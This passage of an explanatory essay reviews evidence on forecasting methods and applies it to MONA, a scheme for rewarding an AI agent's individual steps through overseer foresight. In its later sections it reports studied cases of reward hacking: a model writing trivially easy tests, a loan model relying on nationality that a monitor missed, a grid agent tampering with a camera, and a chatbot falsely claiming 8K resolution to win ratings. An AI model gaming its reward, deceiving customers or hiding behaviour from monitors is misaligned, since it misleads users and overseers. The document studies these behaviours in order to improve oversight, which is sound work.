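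The 1989 experiments also suggest that whether people treat an event as certain affects how they explain it more than whether they place it in the past or the future. When people treated the event as certain, their explanations were longer and relied more on specific episodes. A team might therefore do as well by assuming that its plan will definitely fail as by imagining that it has already failed.

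Most later tests measured confidence. Collins describes an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. A premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group once students had proposed solutions. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop among 53 students who judged a plan for dealing with a security breach. It also reports no clear difference between premortems done alone and in groups, based on another 43 students.

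Lowering people's confidence improves their calibration only if they were too confident. Suppose 70 percent of a company's plans succeed. A premortem that lowers a team's confidence in every plan from 90 to 70 percent improves its calibration, but one that lowers it from 70 to 50 percent worsens its calibration. In both cases, the team is no better at telling which plans will fail.

In *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, or set targets for their own health or for solving anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did them blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and did no more than the others to improve their results. However, the participants worked alone, and a sports fan can't change the outcome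 of a game the way a project team can change its plan.

The number of reasons people are asked to list may also matter. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. The effect depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to list twelve reasons for failure may conclude that failure is unlikely, so asking for every possible reason could sometimes backfire.

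The best evidence that premortems help people foresee problems comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, a scenario taken from a real project. Compared with brainstorming teams, premortem teams found more risks that an expert panel rated both creative and plausible, and were better at naming serious risks that the real project had missed. In another experiment, teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises after a premortem, without taking longer to plan or finish. Both results are encouraging, but one covers a single project and the other only short exercises, so neither shows whether premortems help more when the outcome is years away.

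### Splitting a problem into parts

Decomposition means estimating the parts of a quantity and then combining the estimates. How well it works depends partly on whether people add the parts or multiply them. Suppose a project has ten tasks of ten days each, and the estimate for each task is typically off by three days in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by √10 × 3, or about 9.5 days, which is less than 10 percent of the 100-day total, even though each task estimate is typically off by 30 percent.

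Decomposition, which here means estimating a quantity by multiplying estimates of its factors, can compound errors. If someone estimates a theatre's income from five factors, such as the number of shows and the average ticket price, and each estimate is 20 percent too high, the result will be about 2.5 times the true figure (1.2⁵). Independent errors partly cancel, but someone who already has a fair idea of the total may still do better with a direct guess. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that decomposition helped with extreme and very uncertain quantities but often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse.

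Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested a simpler version in 2004, in which people listed the components of a task before estimating how long it would take. Listing the components led to longer estimates, which reduced the planning fallacy. But it helps only with the parts people think of. The Ericsson developers named 30 of the 94 classes that eventually changed, so even perfect estimates for those 30 would have left out the other 64.

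People can also divide the time horizon into steps. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) describe a method for forecasting something like the price of gold in three months. Forecasters first give a likely range for one month ahead, then for two, and then for three. This makes three months feel further away, so they give a wider and better calibrated range for the third month.

Asking separately for low, middle and high estimates, instead of a single range, also helps. Soll and colleagues report that this raises the share of ranges containing the true answer by about 20 percentage points, because the ranges are wider and better centred. The oncologists who gave well-calibrated ranges for their patients' survival answered similar questions.

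### Starting from similar cases

Reference class forecasting starts from the results of similar past projects. Suppose a firm's last ten software projects took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.8 times as long as estimated. The median is 1.3, so if the team estimates ten months for a new project, the firm should expect 13. If it wants about an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, it should promise 16 months, since eight of the ten projects took no more than 1.6 times their estimate.

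This removes a consistent bias, but it can't reveal which project will take 2.8 times as long.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that good forecasters think this way. It analyses the explanations people wrote for their forecasts in several tournaments. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last such launch was in 2017, which is a first step towards estimating a base rate.

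Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognise when forecasters made comparisons with similar cases. More accurate forecasters made more of these comparisons, as did people who had training or worked in a team. But the program relied on words such as "last", "year" and "average", so it may partly have picked out people who had looked up more data. Even if good forecasters do mention similar cases more often, that may not be why they are accurate.

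The hardest step is choosing the reference class. In the 25-year study of nuclear weapons, two of the 21 candidate countries listed in 1997 had declared themselves nuclear powers and carried out tests by 2022, a rate of about 10 percent. Tetlock and colleagues had excluded implausible candidates such as Iceland and Fiji. If they had included all of the world's roughly 200 countries, the rate would have been 1 or 2 percent. A forecaster could have defended either rate as the starting point for Iran.

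Choosing a reference class is harder for long-range forecasts. A class for a ten-year forecast can include only cases that began at least ten years ago, and conditions may have changed since then. Forecasters who based their expectations of AI on its earlier pace of progress often predicted advances years later than they happened.

### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on training and teamwork that randomly assigned forecasters in the Good Judgment Project to different conditions. The training took about 45 minutes. One version taught people to use reference classes, average several estimates and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. Another taught them to imagine more possible futures. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts,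 and some worked in teams of up to 25.

The table gives average Brier scores from the first year for questions that were open for at least a month. The scores use Brier's original scale, on which a 50 percent forecast on a yes-or-no question gets 0.50.

| | First week of the question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
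| Alone, seeing others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Probability training reduced error by 6 to 10 percent for people working alone, with no clear trend over time. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers all four years of the tournament, reports a range of 6 to 11 percent. Teamwork without training reduced error by 5 percent in the first week and 29 percent in the last, perhaps because team members shared news as it came in. Neither method helped much more when the outcome was further away. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that training and teamwork together also cut overconfidence from 3 percent to 1 percent.

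In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the best 2 percent of forecasters into teams of their own. These superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, about as well as untrained people working alone did in the last week (0.26). Their results didn't fall back towards the average, so their first-year success was not mainly luck. But the experiment can't show how much they gained from working together, because it had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who weren't grouped together.

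*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* challenges the original results on training and teams. It uses a statistical model that estimates each person's ability from their forecasts, allowing for some questions being harder than others. When the model also controlled for factors outside the experiment, the effects of training and teams on ability shrank, largely disappeared or reversed.

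Mellers and colleagues compared people on the same questions and found that the benefits of training and teams remained after adjusting for when people forecast and how often they updated. They also assigned people at random, so training and teams probably did make forecasts more accurate. It is less clear that they improved people's judgment, since a team could also raise its members' scores by changing how they used the site.

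These experiments say little about distant outcomes, since questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days.

### Averaging forecasts

Averaging people's guesses is the easiest method, and it works best when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth. If two people guess 60 and 90 and the answer is 80, they are off by 20 and 10, but their average guess, 75, is off by only 5. If the answer is 100, they are off by 40 and 10, and their average guess is off by 25, which is the same as their average error.

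One person can get some of the benefit of averaging several people's answers by answering twice and averaging the two, ideally giving the second answer after a delay or after assuming that the first was wrong. Soll and colleagues report that this typically gives about half the improvement of averaging two people's answers.

If everyone has the same bias and their noise is independent, the average of n people's forecasts has an expected squared error of

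bias² + noise² / n

Averaging forecasts reduces their noise but not the bias they share. Suppose a group's forecasts are 10 points too high on average, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 20 points. Ignoring any irreducible uncertainty, one person's expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. Averaging four people's forecasts reduces it to 200, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 104, but it can never fall below 100, the square of the bias.

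Averaging forecasts is the only method with direct evidence that it helps more at long horizons. Tetlock and colleagues drew random groups from the people who had forecast nuclear weapons and border changes, and averaged each group's answers. Larger groups were generally more accurate, with diminishing returns, and the improvement was greatest for the 25-year forecasts.

They also tried a more elaborate method that estimates how much each forecaster knows that the others don't. It was the most accurate at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasters had different useful information about the nearer periods, but that their disagreements about the 25-year period were mostly noise.

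The elaborate method started from the actual rate of change in each period, which nobody could have known in advance, so the result for simple averaging is more relevant to real forecasts. Some of the noise may also have come from the study's hurried pace and coarse probability scale, so more careful forecasters might gain less from averaging.

### Forecasting with an AI model's help

In a trial that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published in 2024, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Those with an advanced model were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no forecasts. In the main analysis, an assistant told to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped about as much as one told to forecast well, so some of the benefit may have come simply from discussing the question. Because the questions were about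 the near future, the trial can't show whether AI helps more at long horizons.

Methods designed for people do not necessarily help language models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts that told models to carry out a premortem or to start from a base rate. These prompts changed the models' average error by less than 0.01, no more than chance could explain.

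Now that AI systems forecast at least as well as the best people on standard questions, a person who adjusts a model's answer may make it worse. Soll and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people had a reliable formula to use. Those paid for accuracy more often tried to improve on the formula with their own ideas, and they did worse as a result.

Averaging forecasts could also become less useful if the forecasters use the same AI assistant, because any error in its answer can bias them all in the same way.

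## What the evidence implies for rewarding an agent's steps

Unlike a forecaster's error, an overseer's error about an agent's action also affects training, making that kind of action more or less common. The damage depends mostly on whether the error changes which action gets the higher score.

### How MONA trains an agent

MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it, so the agent learns to set up later rewards:

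credit = reward now + reward at the next step + reward at the step after that + …

Under MONA, later rewards don't count:

credit = immediate reward + foresight reward

The agent therefore looks only one step ahead, and the overseer has to foresee the later consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in ideal cases, an agent trained this way behaves optimally if the foresight reward equals what the best possible agent would go on to earn, and does at least as well as a particular expert if the reward equals what that expert would go on to earn. The agent can surpass the expert, but an action like Move 37 would still have to look promising to the overseer.

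The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training on two short tasks for a language model, using the same scores for both. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The scores for the tests measured whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. After MONA training, the model earned less reward, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

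In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would earn more reward. Ordinary training, unlike MONA training, led to decisions that depended on nationality, even though a monitor found no sign of it in the summaries.

Crude foresight worked in both tasks, but each task had only two steps, and MONA can't stop an agent from gaming the score for a single step. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking.

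### Adding noise to perfect foresight

A third task tested how good the foresight has to be. An agent on a small grid, usually 4×4, has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that interferes with the camera can collect the reward for both boxes. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the exact future value of every situation for an agent that behaves as intended, then added random errors to imitate an imperfect overseer. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward the agent takes into account, which is one in MONA's basic form.

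A one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour when foresight was perfect. With noisy foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, probably because it could then rely more on the real reward for moving a box and less on the overseer's score. If the horizon was too long, the agent learned to interfere with the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some moderate horizon gave strong performance without reward hacking.

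When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost the value of a box, agents with the foresight reward were more prone to reward hacking than agents without it. However, the agents without it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

This is encouraging, but the errors were random, and an overseer's errors may all be biased in the same direction. The researchers could also see where the safe range of horizons ended because they knew what reward hacking looked like in their grid. A developer who couldn't recognise it might see only that reward rose with the horizon, and extend the horizon past the safe range.

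The perfect signal also came from a calculation that nobody could do for real work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that signal with a learned one. Two simple models estimated how likely the agent was to behave as intended and how likely it was to hack the reward, and the foresight reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
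|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect foresight | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned foresight | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data the original team released from runs of about a million training steps. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 steps, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The run mainly shows that imperfect foresight can leave an agent safe but nearly useless, at least early in training.

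### How accurate a ranking needs to be

To choose well between actions, an agent needs rewards that rank them correctly by expected value, which is the average result if the same situation occurred many times. The scores themselves can be far off. Suppose one way of restructuring a database is worth 1 point more than another, and the overseer's judgment of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of s√2, so the overseer ranks the two correctly with probability

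Φ(1 / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks to s√(2(1 − ρ)). The table gives the chance of a correct ranking for one overseer, and for the average of 16 overseers whose errors are independent of each other's apart from any bias they share.

| Errors in each judgment | One overseer | Average of 16 |
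|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 92% | over 99% |
| s = 1 | 76% | over 99% |
| s = 2 | 64% | 92% |
| s = 2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two actions | 87% | over 99% |
| s = 2, and everyone overrates the worse action by 1.5 points | 43% | 24% |

The fourth row describes an overseer who is too optimistic about the whole project and so overrates both actions by similar amounts. Most of the error cancels when the overseer compares them. Doctors can likewise rank patients moderately well while getting most of their survival times wrong.

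In the last row, averaging makes things worse because it removes the noise that sometimes led an overseer to the right answer by luck. For example, an overseer who always overvalues tidy-looking code would teach the agent to write it, and adding 15 colleagues with the same bias would make the rewards for it more consistent.

Training can average out some of an overseer's errors if they vary from one occasion to the next. An agent that faces similar choices thousands of times will then get the right signal more often than the wrong one, even if the overseer is right only 64 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the overseer makes every time.

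Comparing more actions also makes it harder to identify the best one. With s = 0.5, an action that is better than nine others of equal quality gets the highest score only 67 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when there is only one other action. The more actions an agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that the overseer badly overrates.

### Why luck matters less for foresight rewards

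Suppose one design leads to a working program 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time. If an agent tries each design once, there is a 30 percent chance that only the better one works and a 20 percent chance that only the worse one does. The other half of the time, both work or both fail, and the agent learns nothing about which is better. It would need to try each design about 98 times to have a 92 percent chance of seeing the better one succeed more often.

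An outcome reward includes all the luck in a particular run, while a foresight reward includes none, because the overseer scores the step before anything happens. An overseer who can see that the first design is better can say so immediately, even though predicting that it will work would be wrong four times out of ten.

Some of the inaccuracy that forecasting studies report would therefore do little harm to a foresight reward. Failures like the one in the gym study, where forecasters couldn't tell which programmes would work best, matter more.

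Luck still has an indirect effect, because overseers learn which designs are good partly from past results, and they learn slowly when those results are noisy. Foresight also loses its advantage when outcomes are quick to obtain and trustworthy. A developer who can run a program's tests a hundred times in a minute has little reason to ask someone to predict whether it will pass.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

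Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that relying on people's foresight can mislead an agent. They trained some shopping chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation, and others on ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model stood in for the customers during training.

The researchers then tested each of the two chatbots on 100 people. Each participant had to buy a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one earned the maximum score of 1.

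| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, but those who used the first one would have done better on average by buying nothing. In one example, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training had rewarded it for making customers expect a good purchase, whether or not they got one.

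Liang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should see the consequences, or a plausible simulation of them, before giving a rating. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help as long as the chatbot's answers can't influence the simulation's errors, because raising false hopes then doesn't earn the chatbot a better rating.

Farquhar and colleagues take the opposite view and support it with an experiment. In the loan task, they replaced the foresight reward with one based on results. After the model wrote a summary, a fixed copy of the model used it to make the loan decision, and the quality of that decision determined the summary's reward. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but its training again led to decisions that depended on nationality. Letting the overseer see an action's results can therefore bring reward hacking back, even when those results come from a trial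 run and not from the agent's own later behaviour.

Another problem with judging an action afterwards is that the action may change the people who judge it, for example by persuading them that a poor result is what they wanted. If they judge it beforehand, they can object to being persuaded.

Hindsight helped only where the measure of success was sound, so the experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the shop, the revealed outcome was exactly what the customer cared about, while the immediate ratings were unreliable because customers' only source of information was the chatbot they were rating. In the loan task, hindsight did harm because the outcome score wrongly favoured decisions based on nationality.

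The shopping study is also a weak test of careful foresight, because its customers rated their satisfaction after a short chat, while MONA's overseer is supposed to estimate an action's value and may investigate first. An overseer who checked the product list would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution. Farquhar and colleagues would call that claim single-step reward hacking, which they propose to address with other methods, such as giving overseers better tools for checking an agent's work. That distinction is fair, but customers would still buy the wrong television if those tools didn't work well enough.

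Developers can also choose something in between. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the overseer's score, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. In the next, they predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, which allows more ambitious plans. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right option most often. In a less safe option, the overseer hires a better predictor, such as a prediction market. Better predictions don't make the score safer if traders are predicting the agent's final reward, because they may correctly foresee that a hidden trick will earn a high one, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

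### How well people find an agent's mistakes

All of this assumes that people can tell good steps from bad ones. Several studies from 2026 asked people to read records of agents' work and find where it went wrong. These readers had an advantage over an overseer giving foresight rewards, because they could see everything that happened after each step.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. Graduate students in computer science looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never corrected. They typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run, knew that it had failed, and had AI-written summaries to help them navigate. In 310 comparisons between two students who had read the same run, they chose the same step 40 percent of the time, came within five steps of each other 50 percent of the time, and were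 more than 20 steps apart 38 percent of the time.

One run shows why this is difficult. Several agents were planning a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. One agent recorded $317 as the price of a room for two nights, but that was the price for one night. A checking agent approved the budget, and a later correction fixed a different sum but not the room price. The flights and room in the final plan cost $1,230, before any food. The first such misreading was at step 73 of 223, when nothing looked unusual.

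People agree much more when they judge a whole run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that pairs of annotators agreed 89 to 99 percent of the time on whether agents operating a computer had completed their tasks. Locating the critical step seems to be harder in longer runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement between annotators was 0.91 for one set of tasks but 0.67 for a set of longer coding runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 0.67 excludes the 24 of the original 110 runs in which no two of the three annotators chose the same step.

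*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports higher agreement for coding agents, between 0.78 and 0.94 on a similar scale. However, both annotators started from the same AI-written draft, so they may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestions. Such help is hard to avoid because reading everything takes so long. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and an AI model picked out suspicious passages before a person looked at them.

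Two people can agree and both be wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked people's answers against a measurement. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent, restarted the agent many times from various points in each run, and counted how often it went on to succeed. A step that lowers the success rate from 50 to 20 percent is harmful, even if it looks reasonable. The change in success rate is also close to what an overseer giving foresight rewards has to estimate, which is how much an action changes the agent's prospects.

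One person with a software background read 30 of the failed runs and 10 successful ones without knowing which were which. This reader found a mistake in 23 of the failed runs and only one of the successful ones, so the judgments of whole runs were good. But the reader picked the step where the success rate dropped most in only 2 of those 23 failed runs, and picked a later step in 18. The researchers measured the success rate just before and just after ten of the chosen steps, and in five cases it had not fallen.

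These numbers are small, and the measurement is noisy. With 16 restarts on each side, it would miss a real drop from 50 to 40 percent about a third of the time. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time. The reader was therefore probably somewhat better than the figures suggest, though 18 late answers out of 23 is hard to explain by noise alone.

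AI judges had similar trouble. Researchers tested 95 steps across four judges and found that the success rate had not fallen at 64 of them. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in eight of the ten successful runs. These two chose the same step in 52 of 57 runs, so averaging their scores would add almost nothing.

The most damaging step was usually one where the agent was only reading. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 28 percent to zero. People reviewing code miss faults even in lines they can see, and at step 6 the agent had not yet written any code for them to review.

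The readers in these studies had to find one bad step among a hundred. An overseer giving foresight rewards scores each step as it happens, which may be easier because people are often better at judging an option than at finding it. But the overseer also lacks the later evidence that helped the readers. The studies didn't test foresight directly, so we can't tell from them which difference matters more.

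### How large a step to reward

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to reward the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. A step might be one reply in a conversation, one request to a website, or several actions that the developer groups together.

A large step gives the agent room to do something undesirable that the overseer misses. A very small step makes so little difference to the result that it is hard to judge, so small steps help only if they also reduce the overseer's errors. Suppose that two large steps differ in value by 1 point and the overseer's error is 0.5 points, so the overseer ranks them correctly 92 percent of the time. If the developer splits each step into ten equal parts and the error per judgment stays the same, two parts differ by only 0.1 points, and the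 overseer ranks them correctly 56 percent of the time.

Shen and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is a practical problem. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the agent's chances of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half the loss or more. An overseer scoring each action would have had to notice a long series of small differences. Scoring a whole stage of the work, such as the agent's diagnosis of a bug before it starts editing, might be easier. But a whole stage of a highly capable agent's work may be too much for anyone to safely approve at once.

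Developers could find the right step size by experiment. Overseers would score steps of several sizes in advance, and developers would then restart the agent from before and after each step to see whether its chances of success had changed. This would probably take many restarts, since Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 for each run they analysed. Developers would also have to keep the results out of the agent's rewards, because using them to correct individual scores would turn the foresight reward back into an outcome reward and create the same opportunity for reward hacking as in the loan task.
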